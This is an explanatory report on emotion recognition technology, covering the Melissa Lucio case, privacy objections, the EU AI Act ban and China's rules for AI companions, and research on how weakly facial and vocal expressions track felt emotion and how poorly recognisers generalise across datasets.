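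At the sentencing stage, Villanueva showed two photographs of Lucio. One was taken when she was six, the age when a partner of her mother's began to abuse her, and the other came from the interrogation. In both she sat with her head to one side, her shoulders slumped and her hands crossed in her lap. If she had always sat like that, her posture was no better evidence of guilt than Nora's scowl is of anger. Two photographs can't establish a habit, though, and the defence's evidence may have had some of the same weaknesses as the prosecution's. According to the federal appeals judge Oldham (2021), in *Lucio v. Lumpkin*, Villanueva also meant to testify from body language about whether Lucio was telling the truth, but Ellis and colleagues deny this.

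There was other evidence against Lucio. Oldham describes bruises all over Mariah's body and a broken arm that was several weeks old. In the recorded interview, Lucio said she had spanked Mariah hard and bitten her. An officer also testified to hearing her tell her sister on the phone, "I did it," though the sister denied it. A Texas court held in 2011 that any mistake in excluding the experts was harmless, given these admissions. Lucio's lawyers argue that the experts could have explained why an innocent woman would make them. Nobody can say how much Escalon's testimony influenced the verdict, but the jury heard it in a death penalty case.

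The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals halted Lucio's execution on 25 April 2022, two days before it was due. Her lawyers had submitted a statement from Barrett that nobody can determine guilt from a person's movements, and InternetUA credits Barrett's work with helping to stop the execution. Its influence is hard to confirm. *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down* (Runnels, 2026) reports that the court ordered a review of new scientific evidence about whether Mariah's injuries could only have come from abuse. Lucio's lawyers also accused the prosecutors of withholding evidence.

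In 2024 Arturo Nelson, the original trial judge, found Lucio "actually innocent". The appeals court rejected his findings by five votes to four on 24 September 2026, ABC News reports in *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* (2026). The majority said he had relied too heavily on Lucio's interpretation of the evidence. It also held that she had not shown that prosecutors withheld evidence that could have changed the outcome (Ardary, 2026, *Texas court rejects death row inmate Melissa Lucio’s bid for new trial*). But the prosecutors had conceded that they withheld material evidence. Lucio, now 58, is still on death row, and her lawyers plan to take the case to federal court.

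### If the recogniser were always right

Even a recogniser that made no mistakes about what people feel could expose feelings they had chosen to hide. A man whose mother has just received a bad diagnosis may go to work because nobody there knows about it. The recogniser would reveal his fear to the people he was keeping it from.

Some systems, including the Penn State patch and EmoGaze, are designed to detect signals that people can't control. This is useful to a patient who wants a therapist to know more than she can put into words. But it stops an employee from keeping a feeling private in the usual way, by keeping a straight face.

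Asking for consent helps less than it may seem to. If a company lets its staff choose whether to share their stress scores with their managers, the calmest employees have no reason to hide their scores, so they share. Managers then reasonably assume that those who don't are more stressed than average, which gives the next calmest group a reason to share too. As this repeats, even those who most want to keep their scores private gain little by refusing.

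Emotion recognition can also pressure people to perform emotions they don't feel. Northeastern Global News describes the Beijing office where staff had to smile to open the doors, whatever they felt. *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* (2026) describes an installation that the artist Chunyi Shen built on the same principle. It asks viewers to smile and compares the curve of the mouth with a threshold that Shen set by hand. "It asks whether you comply," Shen writes. The work illustrates the pressure clearly, but Shen collected no data from viewers, so it can't show how people respond to such systems over months of use.

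More accurate emotion recognition could increase the pressure on employees. They can pass a smile detector just by moving their faces, whatever they think of the company. If a system could distinguish a real smile from a polite one, an employer could demand real enthusiasm, and employees would have to try to change how they feel.

Nobody wants to forbid people from interpreting one another's faces. A colleague who notices that someone looks upset usually forgets about it or asks what is wrong, while a company can score every employee every minute and keep the results for years. In Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, Jay Stanley of the ACLU describes how cameras that once only recorded people can now be used to judge them automatically.

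The same article describes a much less concerning example. The company Zenus told Hilton Hotels that guests at an event had found the puppies and ice cream more engaging than the open bar. If the hotel learns only about the crowd, it can't hold a guest's bored expression against her. The objection is also weak when someone chooses to wear a stress monitor and only they see the results. It is strongest when the system singles people out and reports to someone with power over them.

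The privacy argument against inferring emotion rests on a judgement about what people are entitled to keep private, so no accuracy test can refute it. Other concerns, such as safety, can still outweigh it. Most passengers would probably accept a pilot losing some privacy if that reliably prevented crashes.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act draws on both arguments. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems to "infer emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace and education institutions". It makes an exception for medical or safety reasons.

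One of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, justifies the ban on the grounds that expressions vary across cultures and situations and even within one person. It also says that the systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and don't generalise well, the same criteria Barrett and her co-authors used in their 2019 review. Its other objections are that the systems are intrusive and that employers and schools have more power than the people they would monitor. Better technology might one day answer the scientific objections, but the intrusion and the imbalance of power would remain.

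The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is data derived from a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The article containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply this limit to it. The ban therefore covers software that infers a worker's anger from her face, voice, posture or typing rhythm, but not software that infers it from the words in her emails, which may reveal just as much.

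The Act also distinguishes detecting an expression, such as a smile, from inferring an emotion, such as happiness, and only the inference counts as emotion recognition. So an office in Brussels could probably install the Canon doors without breaking this rule, even though they obviously pressure people to perform. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under the Act, so the ban doesn't cover a camera that checks whether a driver is falling asleep.

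Under the guidelines, "workplace" has a broad meaning and the exceptions are narrow. The ban protects job applicants as well as employees. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so a shop can't rely on it to catch staff who steal. An employer can't use the medical exception to monitor general stress levels or burnout. Customers have no protection under this article, so a call centre may analyse a caller's voice for anger, but not the voice of the employee who answers.

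The ban also doesn't cover police interrogations. The Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk wherever it remains legal, so software that did what Escalon did would be allowed if it met strict requirements.

The duties apply from different dates.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and schools | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that a system is analysing their emotions | 2 August 2026 |
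| High-risk duties, such as risk management and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), blames the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that it left the transparency duties in place. The ban also remains, and the European Commission's *AI Act* now lists it among nine prohibited practices. Until December 2027, a shop that analyses its customers' emotions has to tell them so, but it doesn't yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. (The police are exempt from telling people when the law allows them to use such a system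 to investigate crimes.)

Some companies had dropped such features before any law required it. HireVue, a seller of video interview software, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces because this added little to an analysis of their words. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion inference from its face analysis service, citing privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups of people. It closed the feature to new customers at once and to existing customers a year later. These decisions did not stop competitors from selling similar products.

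### A Chinese duty to respond to distress

China has new rules that require some companies to act on their users' emotions. At the end of 2025 it published a draft regulation on AI products that imitate people and interact with users emotionally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) said it was unclear whether the draft applied only to AI companions or to nearly all chatbots. The final measures, published in April 2026, are narrower. They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends, but not customer service, work assistants or educational tools. They took effect on 15 July (Science and Technology Daily, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026).

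Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises providers' duties under the rules. If a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If it detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. It must also remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are talking to an AI. The rules prohibit providers from manipulating users' emotions.

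China's measures and the European ban barely overlap. The ban applies to work and school, which the Chinese measures mostly leave out, but not to written text, which is how many people talk to an AI companion. The Chinese measures also require providers to use the inference to help the user, while a European employer might use it to judge an employee.

A well-meaning provider still has to avoid mistakes. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* expected companies to find the draft's requirements extremely difficult to put into practice. One reason is that serious danger is rare, so even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service has a million users, 1,000 of whom are in serious danger, and its detector finds 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. It will flag 900 people who are in danger and 9,990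 who are not, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real. If the service contacted a relative every time, it would needlessly disclose thousands of users' private troubles.

The service still shouldn't ignore the alarms. Asking a user whether he is all right does little harm if the alarm is false, so an 8% chance of serious danger easily justifies it. Calling his mother needs much stronger evidence, which might include his answer. The measures require that call only in a life-threatening situation, which is sensible, but the company still has to decide when it has detected one.

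### People who cannot easily speak for themselves

A serious objection to banning emotion recognition altogether is that the technology might help people who can't readily say how they feel, including some autistic children and people with advanced dementia. Their carers have to guess from faces, sounds and movements. If a recogniser could improve on those guesses, a ban would deny help to people who have few other ways of getting it.

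The European ban is much narrower than that. In a care home it applies only to the staff, and it doesn't cover detecting pain. In schools and workplaces the medical exception allows some assistance, and the Commission's guidelines give helping autistic students and employees as an example. Microsoft made a similar exception when it withdrew emotion inference, keeping it for accessibility tools such as an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. The rules could still cause problems in borderline cases. A teaching assistant might want to use an ordinary app to understand a pupil who doesn't speak, and the school would have to work out whether this counts as medical.

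The argument from error is especially strong for people who can't speak, because they can't tell a carer that the machine is wrong or report their own feelings to help train it. Observers therefore have to label their feelings, as they did for the autistic children in therapy with a robot, so the system may repeat the observers' misunderstandings. Northeastern Global News notes that assumptions about feelings based on facial movements already influence treatment plans for autistic people. A better first step is often to help the person communicate directly, for instance with picture cards or a speech device.

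An alarm from CLIP-AUTT is a good reason for carers to check on a patient, but the absence of an alarm is no reason to withhold treatment. If a nurse had relied on the system to decide who needed painkillers, the two volunteers on whom it did no better than chance might have gone without them.

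## How often a felt emotion produces the predicted expression

CLIP-AUTT did no better than chance on two volunteers in pain, perhaps because their faces barely moved. If people often feel an emotion without showing it, a recogniser that relies on the face will miss it, however well it is trained. Basic emotion theorists expect the predicted expression to appear unless the feeling is weak or the person is hiding it, while their critics expect it only in some situations. Psychologists can test this by making people feel an emotion in a laboratory, asking them what they felt and coding their facial movements.

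### Full and partial expressions

Durán and Fernández-Dols ran three meta-analyses of studies on happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The first included only studies that measured full expressions with the Facial Action Coding System. In these studies, people who felt an emotion showed the full predicted expression about one time in eight (an average co-occurrence of 0.13). The second also included partial expressions and other coding systems, and the average rose to 0.23. The third found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression.

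Le Mau and colleagues cite very similar results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants: a proportion of 0.22 and a correlation of 0.31. On the scale that Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues use for reliability, 0.23 is weak and 0.13 is below the weakest category.

The way an expression is defined can greatly change how often it appears to accompany an emotion. In a 1997 experiment by Fernández-Dols and others, 22 people felt mainly disgust at a scene in a horror film. Basic emotion theory predicts that they would wrinkle their noses and raise their upper lips. Eight wrinkled their noses and nobody raised a lip, according to Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013) in *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*. The rate is 36% if a wrinkled nose is enough and zero if both movements are required. In the same experiment, none of the 11 viewers who reported surprise showed the expected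 face, according to *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*.

In the meta-analyses too, the link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Results also varied between samples, so the averages may be a poor guide to any particular situation. The 23% figure is an average over six emotions, and the figure for anger may be different. If people did scowl in 23% of their angry moments, instead of the 35% assumed in the earlier example, 11% of scowls on an ordinary day and 70% of scowls in a quarrel would mean anger.

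### Why the same numbers can look large

Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. They point out that the association between emotion and expression is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and exceeds 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social behaviour research.

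They also think the true association is even larger, because Durán and Fernández-Dols left out studies that followed the same person through several emotional moments and excluded studies of amusement from their main analyses of happiness. Durán and Fernández-Dols maintained their position in their reply, *Basic emotions do not reliably co-occur with predicted facial expressions*, which was published straight after the comment.

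Part of the disagreement is about the word "reliably". A rate of 13% or 23% is far too low if the word means "most of the time", but a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence of reliability if it means that the association is real and would recur in new studies.

To see what 0.30 is worth to someone looking at one face, suppose that feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve and are related in a straight line (statisticians call this a bivariate normal model). An observer guesses that anyone whose expression is stronger than the median also has a stronger feeling than the median, and that everyone else has a weaker one. With a correlation of r, and the arcsine in radians, the chance of being right is

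P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

For r = 0.30, this is 0.5 + 0.305 ÷ 3.142, or about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. The same formula applies when comparing two people, so the one who smiles more is the happier one about 60% of the time.

Strong expressions are more informative. Someone whose expression is two standard deviations above average, stronger than about 98% of people's, has a 74% chance of feeling the emotion more strongly than the median person. The chance that their feeling is among the strongest tenth is 24%, compared with 10% for people overall, so anyone who assumed such a strong feeling would still be wrong about three times in four.

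Witkower and colleagues are therefore right that the association is large by the standards of social psychology. Social psychologists usually study one influence among many, and their average effect is a correlation of only about 0.2. They can learn a lot from a correlation of 0.30 because they compare groups, where individual differences tend to cancel out. But with the same correlation, an employer who used smiles to sort 1,000 applicants into more and less enthusiastic halves would put about 400 in the wrong half.

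### Comparing people with themselves

The objection about excluded studies matters more for personalisation. Most of the correlations so far compare different people. If Nora smiles more than Emil at the same joke, she may have found it funnier, or she may just smile more in general. Comparing Nora's smiles at 30 jokes with her own ratings of them avoids this problem, because her habits are the same throughout.

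A simple model shows how much habits can hide. Suppose that each person's smile is the sum of a personal habit, a response to how funny they find the joke and some random variation. Suppose also that habits are unrelated to amusement, and that amusement varies as much between people as it does between jokes. Then

r(between people) = r(within a person) ÷ √(1 + h)

where h is the variance of people's usual smiling divided by the variance of one person's smiles from joke to joke. If the within-person correlation is 0.7 and the two variances are equal, the correlation between people is only about 0.5. A recogniser that subtracted each person's usual smile could recover the 0.7. Under the bell-curve model, this would raise its success at guessing the right side of the median from 67% to 75%.

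Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed both kinds of evidence. They consider the average within-person correlation the most informative measure, followed by the percentage of people who react at all. The ranges below come from their review, and some are based on a single study.

| Emotion | People who showed at least part of the predicted expression | Average within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
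| Amusement | 57–100% | 0.56–0.73 |
| Other positive emotions | Not reported | 0.04–0.36 |
| Surprise | Up to 53% | 0.46 |
| Disgust | 11–37% | 0.04–0.35 |
| Sadness | Not reported | 0.10–0.40, and 0.74 in one study |
| Anger | 4% | 0.19 |
| Fear | 6–33% | 0.06–0.11 |

Amusement fits the simple model quite well. Correlations between felt amusement and its expression were typically 0.32 to 0.57 between people and around 0.6 or 0.7 within a person. Single jokes made 57% of people smile, and a clowning experimenter made everyone smile with raised cheeks. But only 23% of people raised both their cheeks and the corners of their lips at the jokes, so a recogniser that required both movements would have missed most of the amusement.

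For the other emotions, comparing people with themselves helps much less. In one experiment on surprise, participants left the laboratory and found themselves in a strange new room, but only 21% to 33% showed any given part of the predicted expression. In the anger study, second graders lost a game and a prize to a child whom the experimenters had told to cheat, and on average only 4% showed anger on their faces. The correlation between the anger they reported and the anger they showed was only 0.06, though teachers and classmates had presumably taught some of them not to make a scene.

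The highest figure for sadness should be treated with some caution. Viewers in that study watched a film of a crying woman, and some may have been copying her face. Observers then judged how sad each viewer looked, and they could have used clues other than the face, such as a lowered head.

Apart from studies of amusement, the best result for basic emotion theory comes from Rosenberg and Ekman, who asked people to recall what they had felt at several moments in two disgusting films. Across all emotions, the matching expression appeared about half the time, well above the averages in the meta-analyses. However, Reisenzein and colleagues think the figure for disgust itself was almost certainly lower.

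Witkower and colleagues are probably right that including amusement and within-person studies would have raised the averages. But most of the increase would come from amusement, which many theorists don't consider a typical emotion. The result is therefore much less useful for detecting anger or fear than for detecting amusement.

The low correlations in the table also suggest that adjusting for a personal baseline would help only a little. If someone's scowls barely follow their own anger, knowing how often they usually scowl won't make the next scowl much more informative. However, these studies looked mainly for the expressions that basic emotion theory predicts, so they are weaker evidence against learning each person's own signals, such as going very still when angry.

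### Weak feelings and hidden feelings

When a face doesn't show a reported feeling, basic emotion theorists' two main explanations are that the feeling was too weak to move the face or that the person suppressed it. Both are sometimes true. Among people with a fear of spiders, for example, 33% of the highly distressed showed at least part of a fear expression when they approached a spider, compared with 6% of the mildly distressed.

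Reisenzein and colleagues doubt that weak feelings explain most of the gap between emotion and expression. For each emotion on the list, some experiments used strong provocations, and even moderate amusement showed on people's faces. Electrodes can pick up muscle activity too slight to see, but studies that used them usually found lower correlations between feeling and expression, probably because the electrodes also picked up activity from other causes. In direct tests, expression followed feeling more closely as amusement got stronger, but not as surprise or sadness got stronger.

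Studies have not consistently found that people show their feelings more when alone, as we would expect if they were mainly hiding them from others. Company made no difference to expressions of surprise. It usually made amused people smile more, especially if the other person was a friend. For sadness and disgust, company increased expression in some studies and reduced it in others. Except for amusement, researchers usually found only a weak link between facial expression and feeling even when people were alone, although people in a laboratory may still behave as if someone is watching.

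The movements that do appear are often ambiguous. For sadness, anger and fear, the predicted movement that appeared most often was a lowered brow. It was also the most frequent reaction to disgusting objects in one set of experiments, and some surprising events produced it as often as raised eyebrows or wide eyes. Reisenzein and colleagues think it may reflect something these states share, such as displeasure, frustration or mental effort. This would explain why a scowl is better evidence that something is bothering a person than that they are angry.

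They suggest that even when someone feels an emotion and isn't controlling their face, an expression may need some further condition, which they call factor X. Surprise was the only emotion for which anyone had looked for this factor systematically. They had ruled out several candidates for surprise, including how new, complex or important the event was, but had not found one that worked. Their review also criticises the rival theories, none of which explains the whole pattern.

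*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) analysed the faces of 24 participants in its most critical condition, in which an automated vehicle with a dynamic driving style encountered a crossing pedestrian. The recognition software classified 15 of the faces as neutral throughout. The researchers compared the videos with the participants' continuous comfort ratings and found no visible reactions that the software had missed, so a better camera or a more accurate classifier would not have helped much with these 15 people.

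The event happened twice, which allows a small test of whether people's expressions are consistent. Only one participant showed the same recognised emotion both times. Another looked happy the first time but not the second. Participants may have felt differently once they knew what was coming, so this doesn't prove that the same feeling produced different expressions. But a system calibrated on the first encounter would have had very little useful information for interpreting the second.

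### Why machine learning has not settled the dispute

Scientists hoped AI would settle whether each emotion has a telltale expression, Northeastern Global News reports. It has not, and Barrett led research into why, according to INDIA New England News' *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions?* (2026). One reason is that researchers' theory of emotion influences what they decide an algorithm should look for.

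In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025), Westlin, Singh and colleagues, including Barrett, used brain scans to demonstrate the problem. They took data from a 2020 study by Horikawa and colleagues, who had scanned five people watching more than 2,000 short videos. Horikawa's team had related the scans to 34 emotion categories, using ratings from other people who had watched the same videos.

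Westlin and colleagues argue that several choices in one of the original analyses made shared categories easier to find. Horikawa's team counted any rating above zero as a 1, which removed differences in intensity, then averaged the ratings over viewers. They kept only the parts of the brain whose activity the ratings predicted best. They also set the algorithm to sort every person's scans into 27 groups, a number taken from earlier research on average ratings, so the analysis couldn't show whether the number of groups differed between people, for example 12 for one person and 14 for another.

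For their reanalysis, Westlin and colleagues summarised each person's whole-brain activity separately and used a statistical model to choose the number of groups, with a score that rewards a good fit but penalises extra groups. The model found 11 to 14 groups per person. The groupings were fairly stable. Across ten runs on the same person's data, their agreement averaged 0.85, where 1 means identical.

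The groups had almost nothing to do with the emotion ratings. On a scale from 0 for no shared information to 1 for complete dependence, the average was 0.014. (The paper also gives 0.01 as an upper limit for all the values, which can't be right if their average is 0.014, but the relationship is tiny either way.)

Westlin and colleagues also report that groups from different people had an average of 7.3% of their videos in common. This is not strong evidence of individual differences, because the average would be about as low if everyone's groups matched perfectly. If two people each had the same 12 groups, each group would overlap completely with one of the other person's groups and not at all with the other 11, for an average of 8.3%. The closest matches are more informative. Some of the first participant's groups shared more than 40% of their videos with groups from two other people, while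 the remaining two participants had no group that reached 40% with anyone else's.

This is better evidence for differences in the five people's brain activity than in their emotions. The emotion ratings came from other viewers, so we can't tell from a mismatch whether the groups followed what the five people felt. The groups were also nearly unrelated to what the videos contained, with an average of 0.026 on the same scale, so they may largely reflect something else that varies in a brain scan. Horikawa's team had also predicted the emotion ratings from brain activity, and Westlin and colleagues did not redo that analysis.

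The new method of fitting a separate model to each person is biased towards finding differences, just as averaging is biased towards finding similarities. The study of actors' faces by Le Mau and colleagues had a related problem, because its method favoured small groups of similar faces. Machine learning can process far more faces or brain scans than a person could, but researchers on either side of the debate can still choose a method that favours their own theory.

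Barrett and Theriault (2025) argue in *What's Real?* that the dispute between basic emotion theorists and their critics is more philosophical than statistical. They say the two sides belong to incompatible research traditions and are talking past each other. When an experiment finds an angry person who doesn't scowl, a basic emotion theorist may suspect a flawed experiment, while a researcher who shares Barrett's view sees the kind of variation her theory predicts.

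That may be true of what anger is, but it is less true of whether a scowl predicts anger. Durán, Fernández-Dols and their critics agreed about the correlation but not about what to call it. Westlin and colleagues propose taking a hypothesis about emotion seriously only once several methods of analysis support it. For faces, researchers could record the same people many times in varied situations and ask them each time what they felt. They could then train one model that assumes people share the same expressions and another that allows expressions to differ from person to person, and compare how well they predict each person's reports on days left out of the training data.

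## Whether general-purpose recognisers hold up on new people and situations

A general-purpose recogniser is trained on one set of people and then used on others, often in places its developers never filmed. Developers usually measure its accuracy by training it on one part of a benchmark, a standard collection of labelled examples, and testing it on the rest. But a shop that buys the model needs to know how accurate it will be on its own customers, under its own lighting.

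### How a benchmark can flatter a model

The test examples usually resemble the training examples much more than they resemble the shop's customers. Often the same team recorded both with the same cameras and had the same people label them. Some speech collections have so few speakers that the same voices appear in both the training and test sets. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) brought together 35 speech collections, including two with only one speaker and one with two. When a collection had fewer than four speakers, they divided the recordings at random, so the model could be tested on a voice it had been trained on.

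Testing on a second collection doesn't always solve this. Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, point out that several large face collections came from similar web searches, so the same picture may be in more than one. Language models add another difficulty because developers train them on huge amounts of material and don't always list what they used. Zhang and colleagues tested two that accept sound. One was trained on at least two of the 35 collections, and the other's developers haven't disclosed its training data.

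Many of the training faces are also posed. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) examined about 380 pictures each from AffectNet and RAF-DB, two collections of internet pictures that researchers treat as samples of everyday expression. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised. For other expressions, they looked for signs such as a well-known actor, a plain studio background, or someone staring into the camera under bright artificial light.

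These percentages are rough, because some people can raise their cheeks on purpose and someone standing in front of a plain wall may really be angry. Khan and Stinson also sampled the same number of pictures for each emotion, while both collections consist largely of happy faces, so the percentages don't give the share of posed pictures in the whole collections. But even if the true shares are half as large, many of the faces meant to represent everyday life come from film sets and photo studios.

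Training on acted speech can make a model worse at recognising subdued emotion. *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) added acted recordings to a speech model's training data, then tested the model on a collection in which sad people speak more quietly and naturally than the actors. The extra data improved the model's overall performance, but the model confused sad speech with neutral speech more often, probably because the actors had performed sadness so intensely.

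Acted and natural speech collections also differ in their labels. Labels for acted speech mostly record the emotion the actor intended, while labels for natural speech record what listeners perceived. So when a model trained on acted speech is tested on natural speech, the kind of label changes along with the kind of speech. None of the 35 collections in *VoxEmo* records what the speakers said they felt.

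Face collections also cover different groups very unevenly. Gaya-Morey and colleagues estimate that 55% of the images in 24 collections show people aged 20 to 40, and only 7% show people over 60. White faces are the most common in the collections that record ethnicity. In Khan and Stinson's samples, only 4% of the pictures showed people with the darkest skin tones.

### Smiles that the software classifies as negative

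To find out whether unequal coverage might affect results, Khan and Stinson ran two models, one trained on AffectNet and one on RAF-DB, on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 pictures in which observers have labelled each person's apparent race. They sampled pictures for each combination of race and predicted emotion and checked whether the person was smiling or had a neutral face.

The table covers the pictures that the models classified as anger, sadness, contempt or disgust. It gives the percentages of these in which the person was in fact smiling or neutral. The last column adds the two percentages.

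| Apparent race | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4 | 32.7 | 56.1 |
| Latino | 29.8 | 42.7 | 72.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7 | 41.6 | 79.3 |
| East Asian | 35.6 | 47.8 | 83.4 |
| Black | 33.0 | 51.2 | 84.2 |
| Indian | 35.2 | 53.9 | 89.1 |

Every group in the table did worse than white people on both counts, although the difference in smiling faces was not statistically significant for Latino people. (People whom observers labelled Middle Eastern also had significantly more neutral faces among their negative predictions, at 51.4%, but not significantly more smiles.)

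These figures show how often a face labelled negative was actually smiling. A smiling job applicant would want to know how often the software labels smiling people negative, which can't be worked out from the table. If one group's pictures contained more smiles, a larger share of its negative predictions would fall on smiling faces even if the models misread every group's smiles equally often. Khan and Stinson also balanced the sample across predicted emotions, so the percentages would be different for a random crowd. The audit still shows that a negative label from these models was less trustworthy for most non-white groups.

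The cause is less clear. One plausible cause is that the training data had too few dark-skinned faces, but the labellers may also have been biased, and the samples contained too few dark-skinned people for Khan and Stinson to check.

### Faces from a different collection

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) reports an early independent test of commercial products on 937 short videos. In about half the videos, people posed one of six emotions, and in the rest, students reacted spontaneously to scenes from films and television. The eight products, including Microsoft's and Affectiva's, identified between 48% and 62% of the emotions correctly, while human observers identified 72%. The two best products came close to human accuracy on the posed faces, but accuracy was lower on the spontaneous ones.

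Even in this comparison, the creators of the spontaneous collection had labelled each video according to how it looked to them. Only three of the 470 videos were labelled as anger. Dupré and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Yitzhak and others, in which one program recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones, while people recognised 88% and 79%.

Face models have improved a great deal since then, at least on their own benchmarks. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) trained three leading models separately on three internet collections, AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW, and tested every version on all three. The table gives the accuracy of the best model, POSTER++, with seven possible answers.

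| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

Some collections are easier than others, so the fairest comparisons are within a column. On RAF-DB, the version trained on AffectNet scored 17 points below the version trained on RAF-DB, even though it did better there than on AffectNet itself. Across the three columns, training on a different collection than the one used for testing lowered the score by 15 to 25 points. For the other two models, the drop ranged from 5 to 26 points.

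Accuracy also hides how badly the models handle uncommon emotions. All three collections contain far more happy and neutral faces than frightened or disgusted ones. On ExpW, the version of POSTER++ trained on that collection was right 73% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.50. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the emotions, so fear counts as much as happiness.)

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from differences in how people label faces. ExpW has many faces labelled neutral, and the version trained on it classified too many AffectNet faces as neutral. If two teams of labellers would disagree about a slight frown, a model trained on one team's labels will sometimes be wrong by the other's, and better technology won't prevent this.

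In a much bigger test, Gaya-Morey and colleagues trained two networks on each of 24 collections and tested them on all the others. Networks trained on RaFD, a set of posed photographs of 67 people, had an average F1 of 0.98 on RaFD and 0.45 on the other collections. Networks trained on AffectNet scored 0.56 on AffectNet and 0.61 on the others, the best such result for any training collection. AffectNet's pictures are more varied and harder to classify, and many of the other collections contain clear, posed faces. A developer who chose training data by its benchmark score would have picked RaFD and got a network that did worse on other collections.

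Four of the 24 collections were designed to capture spontaneous reactions, and the networks did poorly on these even after training on them, with F1 scores of 0.22 to 0.48. The test put the networks at a slight disadvantage because the team used still frames from videos, and a single frame can easily miss a reaction that a shop's camera would record in full.

### Voices in ordinary speech

The gap between acted and everyday expression is just as clear for voices. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-Audio separately on each collection, its macro-F1 averaged 66.0 out of 100 on acted speech and 40.1 on natural speech. A lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because the model stayed below 40 on MSP-Podcast, which has almost 213,000 clips from English-language podcasts.

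Zhang and colleagues count MELD as natural speech, although it consists of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) classes the same recordings as acted because professional actors were performing a script.

A competition at the 2025 Interspeech conference used only podcast speech and attracted 93 research teams (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, 2025). The test had 3,200 clips, divided equally among eight emotions (*MATER*, 2025), so guessing would get 12.5% right. The winning entry, *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), combined 14 models and got 43.2% right.

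This is well over three times the chance level, on material that even human raters often disagree about. But the best entry still chose a different emotion from the raters more than half the time. The winning system's macro-F1 was 0.43 on the test set, compared with 0.47 on clips the team had set aside from the data the organisers supplied. Both sets came from the same podcast collection, so even a small change of test data had some effect.

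Tests across different speech collections give even lower figures. In *SETEAB* (2026), researchers trained four models on each of four collections in turn and tested them on the other three. The best model was right 37.5% of the time on average.

Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, found much better transfer between MSP-Podcast and a Taiwanese Mandarin collection designed to match it, with the same rating procedure. Listeners rated each clip for arousal, valence and dominance (how weak or strong the speaker sounds). In a preliminary test on Mandarin speech, a model trained only on English had correlations with the listeners' ratings about 0.05 to 0.1 lower than a model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin.

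In the final test, the Mandarin model's correlations were 0.61 for arousal, 0.37 for valence and 0.13 for dominance. After ten hours of extra training on Mandarin, the English model scored higher than the Mandarin model on arousal and dominance. It needed twenty hours to match it on valence.

Changing the language therefore reduced performance less than one might expect, and the bigger problem was that valence was hard to recognise from speech even without that change. This gives some support to the view that expressions mean much the same for everyone, although the study covered only two languages and measured agreement with listeners. It also suggests that much of the loss in other tests comes from differences in how teams record and label speech. A company that installs a recogniser in its call centre will probably face those differences too, since its phone audio and customers won't match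 the recordings and speakers in any podcast collection.

### Predicting feelings from the body

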